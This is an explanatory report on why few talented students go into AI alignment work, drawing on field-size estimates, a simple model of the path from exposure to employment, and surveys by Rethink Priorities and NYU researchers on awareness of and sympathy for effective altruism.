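# Why most talented students do not work on AI alignment: lack of exposure, lack of fit, and what surveys show

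## The question, and the steps between a student and alignment work

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers evaluation (tests of what a system can do and how it behaves), security, and policy work against severe harm from AI. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", far fewer than work on climate change. Universities produce many times that number of able graduates in mathematics, computer science and related subjects every year, and nearly all of them go into other work.

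One explanation is lack of exposure, meaning that most of these students have never encountered the problem or the ideas that tend to lead people to it. Exposure here means knowing an idea well enough to say roughly what it is, not just recognising its name. The rival explanation is lack of fit. On this view, most students would do something else even after a good introduction, because they disagree with the argument, agree but don't want to rearrange their lives around it, or lack the skills. There might also be too few jobs for the students who remain.

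The remedy depends on whether students lack exposure or fit. If they lack exposure, talks, courses and books are a cheap way to bring more of them into the field. If they lack fit, most who attend the same talks will carry on as before, and better arguments, training or salaries would do more. Both explanations can be partly true, so it matters how much of the gap each one accounts for.

### Why surveys of effective altruism come into it

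The most detailed evidence on exposure among students concerns effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, describes EA as both an intellectual and a practical project, in which people work out how to benefit others as much as possible and then act on what they find (quoted in *Definition of effective altruism*).

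The effective altruism movement works on several causes. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists global health and development, animal welfare, and the long-term future. The last is based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

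AI alignment is only a few steps from there. If people who will live centuries from now matter, and there could be very many of them, then an event that wipes out their future is far worse than one from which humanity recovers. Advanced AI might cause the first kind of event. Few people work on preventing it, so one more person may make an unusually large difference. EA favors neglected problems in general, and *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, uses this to explain why members so often work on issues that seem obscure or exaggerated to outsiders. It lists "Helping to create the field of AI alignment research" among its examples of the movement's achievements.

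The main reason for treating awareness of effective altruism (EA) as a stand-in for exposure to alignment is that many early entrants to the field came through the movement. A commenter on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile of the problem on the movement's online forum, thought that the people working on existential safety in AI were probably a strict subset of effective altruists. The commenter guessed that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 concentrated on longtermism or existential risk. If that is right, asking why so few people work on AI safety after ten years is much like asking why there are so few effective altruists after ten years. But this is one person's impression, and it leaves out everyone who works on AI safety for reasons other than existential risk. A 2022 survey at New York University found that most students sympathetic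 to EA had not heard of it. That finding bears on alignment only to the extent that awareness of EA is a good stand-in for exposure to alignment.

A student can now reach alignment work through machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, without ever encountering the movement. *You should go to ML conferences* (2024) describes parts of alignment and safety as "completely mainstream" at the large academic conferences, and finds that about a third of the best-paper awards at one of them, ICML, went to papers relevant to safety or alignment. The organisers of a safety meet-up at another conference, ICLR, reported that similar gatherings in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people each.

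Publication figures show the same pattern. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and 2026, using their titles and abstracts. The share on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (with NeurIPS 2026 still to come). Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text. The search missed some links, about a tenth of affiliations by its makers' estimate, but far too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Presumably many of these researchers were not influenced by EA. Some may also have no interest in existential risk, since the category includes topics such as adversarial robustness, the study of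 inputs designed to make a model fail.

Public interest in AI surged after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and a student may also have read about the risks in the news. Others may take a course. One introductory course has separate tracks for technical alignment and governance, and the Center for AI Safety offers another for people with a technical background.

Awareness of EA can also overstate awareness of alignment. Someone who knows EA as a movement about giving to effective charities in poor countries could explain it correctly and may never have come across alignment. So the share of students who know of EA could be higher or lower than the share who know of alignment. It is a better guide to the past, when much of the field came from the EA movement, than to students choosing a career now.

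### How many people do the work

Estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and cites a 2025 analysis with a total of 1,100.

The 1,100 are full-time equivalents, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The figure comes from a list of more than a hundred organisations, with the relevant staff at each estimated from team pages, published work and a good deal of judgement. The estimates err in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, counted about 18 technical staff there where the list had 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people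 listed there worked on topics specifically relevant to advanced AI. The list probably misses more people than it wrongly includes, because plenty of academics work on safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation. 80,000 Hours also considers the total an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks of all kinds. For comparison, it notes that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

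A 2023 comparison that still circulates set about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The larger number was a guess that relied on attendance of 30,000 at ICML in 2021, and the smaller one was, even then, a generous count of technical safety staff. The ratio is now out of date because the safety figure has at least doubled, and the two groups are much harder to separate now that safety papers make up a twelfth of those at the main conferences.

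The counts so far cover AI safety. Alignment itself is a smaller field, and its size came into dispute in June 2026. *PSA*, a short post by two people who work on AI safety, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. They counted the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a theoretical programme that Paul Christiano originated; probably a new group called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and a few people at universities or working independently. They wrote that the rest of the safety community does less direct work: capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations, and control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if its aims are bad. They did not call this a mistake, and said that neither of them works on alignment either. In a later edit they conceded that the original title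 had been "unnecessarily provocative" and that they had no firm view on where to draw the line.

One commenter argued that the post defined alignment work too narrowly. The commenter also counted research on supervising systems whose output people struggle to check, on how training generalises to new situations, and on interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model works by examining its internals. By this count, "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, which is fewer than outsiders might think but far more than almost nobody. Other commenters defended the narrow list, arguing that researchers can learn little about superintelligent models from methods that succeed on current ones, and that these methods may succeed only because current models are weak.

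The disagreement over how many people work on alignment is mostly about whether lessons from present systems carry over to much more capable ones. Someone who thinks they do will count most of the people who try to make current models honest, while someone who thinks they don't will count a few dozen theorists. 80,000 Hours mostly avoids the word "alignment" because its definitions vary so much. It collects six from the literature, from Christiano's, on which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, to a much stricter one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which requires no unintended behaviour in response to any physically possible input. If alignment includes getting today's systems to do what their developers intend, as it does in ordinary usage, "a few hundred" is the better figure, though this is one commenter's informed guess and nobody has published a list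 to back it.

The narrow count still shows that lack of exposure isn't what keeps people in AI safety from working on aligning superintelligent systems. All of them have heard of the problem, and by the post's estimate most work on something else.

### From student to worker

Between a capable student and a job in alignment lie several steps. The student has to hear of the problem, agree that it is real and important, be willing to act on that view, be able to do the work, and find a place to do it. A simple expression for the number who get through is:

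W = min(P, N × e × a × m × s)

- W is the number of people who end up working on alignment.
- N is the number of talented students in the population under study.
- e is the share of those students with exposure to the problem.
- a is the share of the exposed who agree that it deserves serious work.
- m is the share of those who agree who have the motivation to change their plans.
- s is the share of the motivated who have the skills, or can acquire them.
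- P is the number of places: jobs, doctoral positions, fellowships and grants.
- "min" takes the smaller of the two quantities, so there are never more workers than places.

The exposure explanation is that e is small. Fit is the product a × m × s. Each share applies only to students who passed the previous step, so a is the level of agreement among students who have heard of the problem, which a poll of all students would not measure. N and P must cover the same period, so if N counts one year's graduates, P is the number of openings that year.

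Because the shares multiply, no single share is "the" cause of a small W. If each of the four were one in ten, one student in 10,000 would get through, and a tenfold rise in any of them would have the same effect. The expression can be used to calculate how much W would change if one share rose and the others stayed the same. Exposure can raise W only so far, because telling every student about the problem raises e to 1, which multiplies the number of candidates by 1/e. If half the students already know, universal exposure can at most double that number.

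That ceiling assumes that students who have not heard about alignment are no more receptive than those who have, and they are probably less receptive on average. People who attend a talk on existential risk, or read a long essay about it, tend to be interested already. This selection effect (a difference between groups that comes from who entered them) makes a, m and s look higher among students who have heard than they would be among the rest. The effect is weaker where chance decides who hears, for example where one university has an active student group and a similar one has none.

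The cap matters as much as the shares. Once there are more qualified candidates than places, further exposure adds applicants without raising W, though employers may then hire better people. P is not entirely fixed, since some newcomers start organisations or bring a topic into a laboratory that had never worked on it.

Real careers also don't always follow the steps in order. Some people take a job on a safety team because the research is interesting or the pay is good, and form a view about the risks later or not at all. The expression leaves these people out, and the growth of safety research within ordinary machine learning suggests that their number has increased.

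The number of talented students, N, depends on the meaning of "talented", which writers have never agreed on. They have used high scores on standardised tests, admission to a selective university, and results in competitions such as the mathematical olympiads. All three are rough proxies. Tests and olympiads reward quick, accurate solutions to problems that somebody else has already solved, whereas a researcher has to find a problem worth posing and may spend a year on it without knowing whether an answer exists. Admission to a selective university reflects family income and schooling as well as ability. Competition results leave out the many strong students who never entered.

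All three proxies also favour technical research, while the work that 80,000 Hours recommends includes policy, information security, operations, journalism and grantmaking, for which an olympiad medal is a weak guide to ability. The choice of proxy also affects how small the field looks. Alignment has several hundred researchers. That is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of people a year who score in the top one per cent on a national test in a large country, but not obviously small compared with the few hundred worldwide who win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

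## How many students have heard of effective altruism

Most of the figures on how many people have heard of EA come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also surveys members of the EA movement. Its estimates for American adults range from about 1% to 6.7%, depending on the year and on how much a person has to know about EA to be counted. Estimates are slightly higher for students, and higher still for students at selective universities.

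### Why a direct question fails

In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA, based on a sample of 1,000. Rethink Priorities ran a survey that October and estimated that 16% of US adults would claim to have heard of it (the plausible range was 13% to 20%). When it tested what those people knew, only 3% of all US adults passed a basic check and about 1% passed a stricter one, so roughly four in five of the people who claimed to have heard of EA failed the basic check.

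This is over-claiming, in which respondents say they have heard of something they have not. Rethink Priorities doubts that many of them are lying. More often, a term sounds familiar, and respondents aren't sure and don't want to look ignorant. Asking "Are you familiar with X?" increases over-claiming because people tend to answer yes.

People are especially likely to say they have heard of "effective altruism" when they haven't, because the name consists of two ordinary words. Asking them what the term means doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. Many respondents who had never encountered the movement worked out from the name that it must be about finding the most effective ways to help others, and some of them said so when explaining their answer.

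### The April 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a way around these problems. In April 2022, the organization recruited 6,130 American adults through Prolific, an online panel popular with academics, and asked them to tick the terms they had heard of on a long list that included EA and 19 unrelated items. To make guessing harder, the survey gave no hint that it was about charity or a social movement.

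The list included some terms so rare that hardly anyone should have heard of them, such as "gastronomic realism". The researchers did not include invented terms because they feared respondents would notice the trick and start looking things up. Rare terms were hard to find because many candidates turned out to be better known than EA, including the Cutty Sark, a nineteenth-century sailing ship. In the unchecked results, EA ranked between the Barbizon school of painting and the word "verisimilitude".

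Anyone who ticked EA then rated their own understanding on a four-point scale, from "I have not heard of it" to a thorough understanding. They also explained in their own words what the term meant and where they had come across it. One researcher sorted all the explanations and a second reviewed the results, without seeing the respondents' age, sex or other details. They applied two standards:

- An explanation met the stringent standard if a person would be very unlikely to write it without having encountered EA. Using evidence and reason to do the most good with one's donations or career would qualify. A mention of Peter Singer, a philosopher closely associated with the movement, also counted in a respondent's favour.
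- An explanation met the permissive standard if it was broadly right but vaguer, so that the respondent had probably encountered EA. "Doing as much good as possible" is an example.

Mistakes did not disqualify respondents, since someone who thought that EA was only about randomised trials of charities had plainly heard of it. Exposure, as defined earlier, is closer to the permissive standard, although that standard also counts people who guessed well.

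The survey ended with a list of made-up people. About 95% of respondents ticked none of them, and the researchers dropped the rest, but some over-claimers remained. In the whole sample, 2.8% said they had heard of gastronomic realism, a made-up term, compared with 8.2% of those who met the permissive standard and 10.4% of those who met the stringent one. If the stringent group were more reliable, its share should have been lower. Rethink Priorities suspected that some people had looked up EA before explaining it, which would produce a very good answer. Removing everyone who ticked gastronomic realism would cut both the permissive and stringent estimates by about a tenth.

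The check also undercounts, because some people who have encountered EA forget what it means and fail. The researchers thought over-claiming was the larger problem, so they expected their figures to be too high.

They then adjusted the sample to match the population. A statistical model estimated how the chance of having heard of EA varied with age, sex, education, income, race, party and state. The researchers averaged these estimates across all combinations of the characteristics, weighting each by its share of the population. The shares came from census data, with party added from a large election survey. A simpler method, which gives more weight to respondents from under-represented groups, gave almost the same results. Neither method corrects for traits it leaves out. If people who fill in academic surveys online also read more widely online than others of their age and education, the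 estimates are still too high.

Among all adults, 6.7% had heard of EA by the permissive standard and 2.6% by the stringent one, though 19% would claim to have heard of it. The figures for students were about the same, at 7% and 2.8%. For students at the 50 highest-ranked universities, they were 7.9% and 4.1%. Awareness appeared higher still at about 15 of the most selective universities, but there were too few respondents there to give a figure.

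Among students at the top 50, 44% claimed to have heard of EA, more than twice the share of adults overall. Students' awareness is only about a fifth higher than adults' by the permissive standard, and about three fifths higher by the stringent one. A poll that asked only whether people had heard of EA would therefore overstate both how many students know of it and how much more likely they are to know of it than other adults.

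Students' subjects matter because alignment draws heavily on computer science and mathematics. Among people who had studied at university, those from the humanities were the most likely to have heard of EA, perhaps because the category includes philosophy. Science and engineering graduates were no more likely to have heard of it than anyone else. Current students in engineering, computer science and mathematics were among the most aware groups, but each group was small, so the estimates are imprecise.

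### A correction for over-claiming

Reading thousands of explanations is slow and depends on the reader's judgement. A quicker correction is to ask about an invented term, because everyone who claims to know it must be over-claiming. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a repeated survey of US adults that began in 2024, includes the invented term "globally neutral advocacy". In the February to April 2025 wave, Rethink Priorities estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of EA and 8% would claim to have heard of globally neutral advocacy.

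Suppose that everyone who has heard of EA ticks it, and that a share g of everyone else ticks it by mistake. If t is the share who have really heard and c the share who claim to have, then:

c = t + (1 − t) × g, which gives t = (c − g) / (1 − g)

With c = 0.12 and g = 0.08, t is 0.04 / 0.92, or about 4.3%. Because the two published figures are rounded, t could be anywhere from 3.3% to 5.4%.

The calculation assumes that people who have never heard of EA are as likely to tick it as to tick globally neutral advocacy, which is doubtful. Only 5% of adults claimed to have heard of longtermism, so the same formula gives an impossible minus 3% for the share who really have. The wording of a term evidently changes how many people think they know it. "Effective altruism" may well attract more mistaken ticks than the invented term does, and the result is very sensitive to this. If g is 10%, t falls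 to 2.2%, and if g is 11%, it falls to 1.1%.

Rethink Priorities read the explanations from the same wave and put the figure at 1% to 2% by the permissive standard. The difference from 4.3% could come from extra over-claiming, or from two or three people in every hundred who have come across the name but couldn't say what it stands for. In estimating who might go on to work on alignment, such people belong with those who have not heard of effective altruism.

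The formula can also be used to estimate the share of mistaken ticks from the claimed and permissive figures. For the April 2022 survey, the estimate is 13% for all adults and 39% for students at the top 50 universities. Either these students over-claim three times as readily as other people, or many of them have seen the name somewhere and remember nothing about it. Both are plausible, since students often come across terms they only half know. In either case, an over-claiming rate measured on the general public can't be used to correct a survey of students at selective universities.

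### Surveys since the collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, publicly promoted EA. Its collapse in November 2022 put the movement in the news, and awareness might have jumped as a result. Rethink Priorities has surveyed Americans before and since:

| Survey | Claim to have heard | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, students | 22% | 10–15% (single standard) | – |
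| April 2022, adults | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| April 2022, students | – | 7% | 2.8% |
| April 2022, students at top 50 universities | 44% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| October 2023, adults | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024, adults | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025, adults | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The table's figures for awareness among adults drop by three quarters between 2022 and 2024, a period when the movement was in the newspapers more than ever, but Rethink Priorities doesn't conclude that awareness fell. *Pulse 2024*, its summary of the first Pulse wave, describes the results as similar to earlier ones and finds no reliable increase since the crash.

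Changes in method probably explain much of the fall. In Pulse, the researchers excluded explanations that respondents had copied or lightly reworded from a website, the kind of answer that had worried them in 2022. They also asked for an explanation only from people who rated their own understanding as at least basic. That rule can't have mattered much, because the 2022 team tried a similar one and its totals barely moved. Another change pushed the figure up, because respondents who connected EA with FTX or Bankman-Fried met the stringent standard however little else they knew.

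The estimated share of students who had heard of effective altruism (EA) fell from 10–15% in early 2021 to 7% in April 2022. Rethink Priorities attributes the drop mainly to judging respondents' explanations of EA more strictly. The unweighted shares who claimed to have heard of EA were almost equal in the two surveys, at 21.9% and 22.8%.

The share of adults who said they had heard of effective altruism also fell, from 19% to 12%, and that figure doesn't depend on anyone judging their answers. But the list of terms and the recruitment had both changed, and either change could affect how many people ticked the term by mistake. Only the two Pulse waves used methods similar enough to compare, and Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between them. The surveys would have missed a small change, because only 39 of the 4,890 adults in the 2024 wave met the stringent standard and another 34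 met only the permissive one.

*Pulse 2024* had too few aware respondents to give a useful figure for students, but it confirms that people who attended certain elite universities are more aware of effective altruism than other university attendees. It also mentions separate work at elite American universities, which suggested that awareness there "could on average be over 10%".

### Surveys at selective universities

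In 2022 Rethink Priorities announced that it was recruiting about 5,000 more students, enough for finer estimates. The student results it has since mentioned come from elite universities, and it described them as unpublished in a comment under *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023).

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) gives a few numbers from a campus survey. Interviews between November 2022 and February 2023 found 233 students who had encountered EA, of whom 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The post doesn't give the total number of students interviewed, but it says 1.1% of all respondents mentioned FTX. It originally counted 18 such people, and the percentage may not have been updated when the count was corrected to 13. If 1.1% corresponds to 18 people, the sample was about 1,600 and 14% of it had encountered EA. If it corresponds to 13, the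 sample was about 1,200 and the share was 20%. Both shares are consistent with "over 10%" and well above the 2022 estimate for the top 50 universities. By comparison, the 2022 survey at New York University put clear knowledge of EA at 7.4%.

Awareness probably varies considerably by place. Rethink Priorities expects it to be unusually high among young people in Silicon Valley and at elite universities with their own EA groups. In Rethink Priorities' 2021 survey, students had most often heard of EA through their education, and classes and campus life were also among the main sources at elite universities. Only 7.7% of EA's own members first heard of it from an EA group. So much of students' exposure comes from teachers who aren't trying to recruit them.

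Awareness is far higher among young people who apply to programmes for altruistic students. Leaf, a British organisation, runs programmes for teenagers aged 15 to 18 and advertises them to the "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic". In 2023, 120 people who had been offered places filled in a form, and 63 of them said they had already heard of EA. Thirteen of the 63 then left their answer blank or gave one that suggested a misunderstanding, which leaves 50, or about 42% of the group. Excluding those who had heard of EA through Leaf itself or Non-Trivial, a similar programme, the share is a little under a quarter.

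These teenagers are a tiny, self-selected group, but they illustrate a selection effect that makes any average exposure rate hard to interpret. If 5% of all students have heard of EA, the share among those who would respond well to it could be several times higher.

### Comparing those who have heard with those who join

Surveys of awareness become more informative next to surveys of the movement's members. If a group makes up a larger share of members than of people who have heard of EA, then its members must join more readily, or stay longer, once they have heard. For two groups A and B:

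relative rate of joining = (members in A / members in B) ÷ (aware people in A / aware people in B)

A result of 1 means that exposure alone accounts for the make-up of the movement. Anything else points to fit.

Members of the EA movement tend to be young, but young people are not especially likely to have heard of it. In the April 2022 survey, the median age of people who had heard of EA was 37, while the median age of American members was 27. People aged 18 to 24 were somewhat less likely to have heard of EA than people aged 25 to 44, and awareness peaked among people in their forties.

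Awareness can accumulate with age, since someone who hears of EA at 24 and ignores it still counts as aware at 37. But the movement had been publicly prominent for only about ten years by 2022, so people much over 35 had no extra years in which to hear of it. Older people also tend to have more education and income, which are both associated with greater awareness. Rethink Priorities suggests that younger people may be more interested in changing career, which would make them a better fit.

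Unpublished data from the movement's own survey suggest that about 40% of new members are students. If 8% of American adults are students, they also make up about 8% of those who have heard of EA, since students are about as aware of it as other adults. The same formula then gives students a rate of joining nearly eight times that of non-students. This estimate is surely too high. The formula compares new members with everyone who has ever heard of EA, and many of the older people in the latter group heard of it when they were students. It also applies American awareness figures to an international movement. Even a much smaller multiple would mean that introducing EA to a student is more likely to produce a new member than introducing it to an older adult.

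The sex ratio is harder to interpret. By the stringent standard, 3.0% of men and 2.1% of women had heard of EA in 2022. If both were equally likely to join after hearing of it, men would make up about 59% of the movement. Instead, 70.5% of members were men and 26.9% were women, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The ratio among people who had heard of EA was only 1.4 to 1, so men in that group were 1.8 times as likely as women to have joined and stayed. On these figures, the difference in exposure explains some of the imbalance but not most of it.

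In the 2025 wave of Pulse, however, Rethink Priorities found that men were two to three times as likely as women to be aware of EA, a gap that could account for nearly all of the movement's gender imbalance. This ratio can't simply replace the old one, because it is based on a small number of aware respondents and most current members joined years earlier. But women who had not heard of EA responded to a short description of it more warmly than the population as a whole. This is evidence against the idea that the movement has few women because its basic ideas put them off, although liking a description doesn't mean someone would join.

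These ratios compare groups with one another and don't measure what share of the people who hear of EA go on to join. A sceptical reader of the 2022 results thought the true share of Americans who met the stringent standard was nearer 0.1%. The reader argued that the movement's online forum had only thousands of participants and that it was hard to believe six million Americans had heard of EA. Rethink Priorities replied that 0.1% would imply one moderately engaged member for every 50 people who had heard of EA, and that far more people than this must hear of it and do nothing. With the same number of members, awareness of 1% implies one member for every 500 people who have heard of EA, and awareness of 2.6% implies one for every 1,300.

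By any of these numbers, nearly everyone who has heard of EA stays out of it. We shouldn't attribute all of this to lack of fit, because most of these people have heard very little about EA. In the 2022 survey, many of those who could explain EA knew of Singer, but most recognised none of its other leading figures, and few recognised its main organisations.

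## The New York University survey of sympathetic students

To find out how many students who have never heard of EA would like it, researchers have to explain it to them and record their reactions. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, did this at New York University (NYU), which has about 51,000 students. They concluded that 8.8% of students there were very sympathetic to EA, and that only about one in seven of that group already knew what it was.

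The survey covers exposure and agreement, two of the steps that lead a student to alignment work, but it covers them for effective altruism rather than alignment. It also includes several questions about AI, to which the students responded less favorably.

### Who took part

The survey ran on 25 and 26 April 2022 under the title "NYU Student Values Survey". Participants typically took about 19 minutes and received a $20 gift card, which they could exchange for a $20 donation. Caviola and colleagues advertised on social media and by email, and paid participants extra for recruiting other students. They asked participants not to mention EA to the people they invited and not to seek out EA supporters. Of the 1,045 students who took part, 107 failed an attention check or finished in under seven minutes, leaving 938 for analysis.

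The 938 students had almost the same ratio of men to women as the university, and slightly over half were undergraduates. The sample somewhat overrepresented students of science and technology, especially computer science, and underrepresented students of arts and media.

Two thirds of participants (66.8%) arrived through a link from another participant, and 13.3% said that someone they took to be a member of the EA community had introduced them to the survey. Two checks suggest that this recruitment had only a small effect on the share of EA supporters in the sample. First, leaving out the 13.3% lowered the share who knew what EA was only from 7.4% to 7.1%, and those participants did not differ significantly from everyone else in their agreement with EA. Second, based on the records of the university's EA group, about 0.4% of all students took part in it, so the sample should have included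 about four of them. Eight participants (0.85%) described taking part, an excess of only four people.

Recruitment by referral also makes the survey's estimates less precise, and neither check addresses this. Friends tend to share subjects, interests and politics, so 938 students recruited largely through one another provide less information than 938 chosen at random. The usual margins of error assume random selection, so they are too narrow for this survey.

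### The order of questions and the introduction to EA

Caviola and colleagues first asked participants whether they had heard of "the school of thought Effective Altruism". Anyone who answered "yes" or "not sure" then had to explain it. Later, everyone read a one-page introduction to EA, rated how much they agreed with it and how interested they were in learning more, and wrote down what they liked and disliked. They also answered questions about what they could imagine doing, such as giving away a tenth of their income.

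Students then read a short text on existential risk and an argument about AI, and were asked to estimate the chance of human extinction. Only after this did they rate their interest in various careers. The survey ended with links to a newsletter and other resources.

The introduction to EA set out three principles: help as many individuals as possible by as much as possible, count everybody roughly the same, and use reason and evidence to decide how to help. Students read that, according to experts, the most effective charities tend to be hundreds of times more effective than typical ones. They also read that it is often cheaper to help people in poor countries, that trillions of people may live in the future and matter too, and that animal suffering matters. The text did not mention AI or extinction and contained no objections to EA.

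### From 40.7% to 7.5%

When asked directly, 40.7% of students said they had heard of EA, but judging by their written explanations, only 7.4% (69 students) clearly knew what it was. Students also over-claimed on another question, where 14.7% called themselves members of the EA community, twice the share who could explain EA. Presumably many of them only meant that they favoured effective ways of helping.

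Men rated their familiarity with EA slightly higher than women did, but were no more likely to explain it correctly. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, found greater awareness among men in the 2025 wave of its Pulse survey.

After reading the introduction, students rated their agreement at 4.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A quarter of them (235 students) scored 6 or 7, and only 25 of these had clearly known what EA was. Students who scored below the midpoint often objected that personal connections should count in doing good, that EA lacks empathy, or that treating everyone as equal ignores minority groups. Others found EA too idealistic or too Western.

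Agreement with a one-page summary is easy to give, so Caviola and colleagues set a more demanding test. To count as EA-sympathetic, a student had to score at least 5 out of 7 on each of four measures:

- agreement with the introduction
- interest in learning more about EA
- effectiveness-focus, a tendency to want help to go where it achieves most
- expansive altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including distant strangers

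Eighty-three students (8.8% of the sample) passed all four measures. Most of the others failed at least one of the last two. Only 111 students passed both of those, and 28 of them failed on agreement or interest.

Of the 83 sympathetic students, 12 (14.5%) clearly knew what EA was before the survey. The other 71 are about 7.5% of the whole sample. If the same share holds among NYU's roughly 50,000 students, about 3,800 of them would be sympathetic to EA without already knowing what it is.

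In the sympathetic group, 12 students clearly knew EA, 13 gave half-right explanations of it and 58 (69.9%) clearly did not know it. Adding the 13 half-right explanations to the 58 brings the share to 85.5%. Under the coding rules in *NYU Student Values Survey April 2022 Free Response Questions*, an explanation was half-right if it touched on ideas relevant to EA but missed a key point. For example, a student might write about using evidence to help people without mentioning doing the most good.

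The estimate of 3,800 therefore counts every student who gave a half-right answer as unfamiliar with EA. Counting only the 58 gives 6.2% of students, or about 3,100 people. The higher number is defensible because students can guess a half-right answer from the name, but some of the 13 had probably come across EA.

The group of 83 was also small. Even with random sampling, the 14.5% would be consistent with a true share of about 8% to 24%. The main finding holds across that range, because even at 24%, about three quarters of sympathetic students would not have known what EA was.

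Sympathetic students were about twice as likely to know EA as the rest of the sample (14.5% compared with 6.7%). Hearing about EA may make people more sympathetic, or the difference may be a selection effect. The survey can't separate these explanations because students weren't randomly assigned to hear about EA beforehand.

### The two scales

Caviola and collaborators had developed the scales for effectiveness-focus and expansive altruism in ten earlier studies. They started with a long list of statements, dropped those that did not predict interest in EA, and found that answers to the rest formed two distinct groups. Each scale has six statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. A respondent's score on a scale is the average of the six ratings.

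One of the statements on expansive altruism is about being willing to make significant sacrifices for people in need whom the respondent will never meet. Others concern the well-being of people thousands of years from now and the suffering of other species. For effectiveness-focus, respondents imagine having limited time or money to do good, then rate statements about uncomfortable choices, such as whether it would be right not to help one person if that let them help more people.

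The two traits are only weakly related. Among the NYU students, the correlation between them was r = .24, where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship. Many people who would give up a lot for strangers dislike choosing between those strangers by results, and many who are comfortable with such choices would not give up much. Far fewer people score highly on both:

| Group | People | 4 or more on both | 5 or more on both | 6 or more on both |
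|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, recruited online | 534 | 49% | 14.0% | 3% |
| NYU students | 938 | 51.5% | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 95% | 81% | 33% |

The US adults averaged 4.4 on both scales. The NYU students averaged 4.6 on expansive altruism and 4.2 on effectiveness-focus, and the effective altruists averaged 5.6 and 6.0.

Students at a selective university were slightly less likely than other Americans to score 5 or more on both scales, though the difference could be due to chance. Smaller groups of students did no better. In an earlier sample of 96 NYU undergraduates, most of them studying business or economics, 6% reached 5 on both scales. A teaching assistant at Stanford gave the statements to 27 first-year students in a class called "Preventing Human Extinction", and only one scored above 5 on both. People who choose such a class presumably have some interest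 in extinction, so the scales may be a poor way to find students who would work on existential risk.

The scales distinguish members from the public, since 81% of effective altruists pass compared with 14% of US adults, but they are much less useful for predicting who will join. If one adult in seven passes, nearly all of those who pass must be outside the movement, whether or not they have heard of it. Some members may also have scored lower before they joined and adopted the movement's way of thinking afterwards. The researchers accepted that this was plausible, particularly for effectiveness-focus.

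A commenter on the earlier studies objected that the developers had chosen statements partly for how well they predicted interest in EA, which can make the traits look more closely connected with that interest than they are. For instance, one statement in the expansive altruism scale is about changing career to help people in need, so it is no surprise that people with high scores say they would consider changing career.

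*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 members of the public on subscales with the same two names. The effective altruists scored higher on both. The study also tested 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. These donors scored higher than the public on expansive altruism but lower on effectiveness-focus. Yet when asked to allocate money between charities, they chose the effective ones more often than the public did. So someone can score low on effectiveness-focus and still give effectively, and a requirement of 5 out of 7 probably excludes some students who would behave much as effective altruists do.

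### Reactions to existential risk and AI

In the second text, students read what existential risks are and that some people put the total risk this century at one in six, an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. They also read that human-caused risks are the most severe and that reducing existential risk may be a key moral priority. Their agreement averaged 4.6, slightly below their agreement with EA. When asked whether reducing existential risk is one of the most important global problems, 25.7% answered 6 or 7.

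Students then read an argument that making sure AI is developed safely might be one of the most important problems to work on, because some experts believe that the biggest risks of human extinction come from uncontrolled AI and that extinction could happen this century. They rated the argument's plausibility at 3.9 on average, just below the midpoint, and 19.2% gave it 6 or 7.

For careers, Caviola and colleagues asked students to assume that they had the skills to help. The options were:

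- reducing risk from AI
- reducing risk from engineered pandemics
- reducing risk from conflict between great powers
- reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms
- reducing extreme poverty in low-income countries
- persuading others to give to, or work on, the most effective causes
- earning a very large income in order to donate it

On average, students were more interested than not in all seven. Extreme poverty was the most popular and AI the least, even though the students had just read an argument for working on AI safety. Students were asked to set skills aside, so low confidence in their technical ability shouldn't explain the result, although some may have found it hard to imagine having skills they lack.

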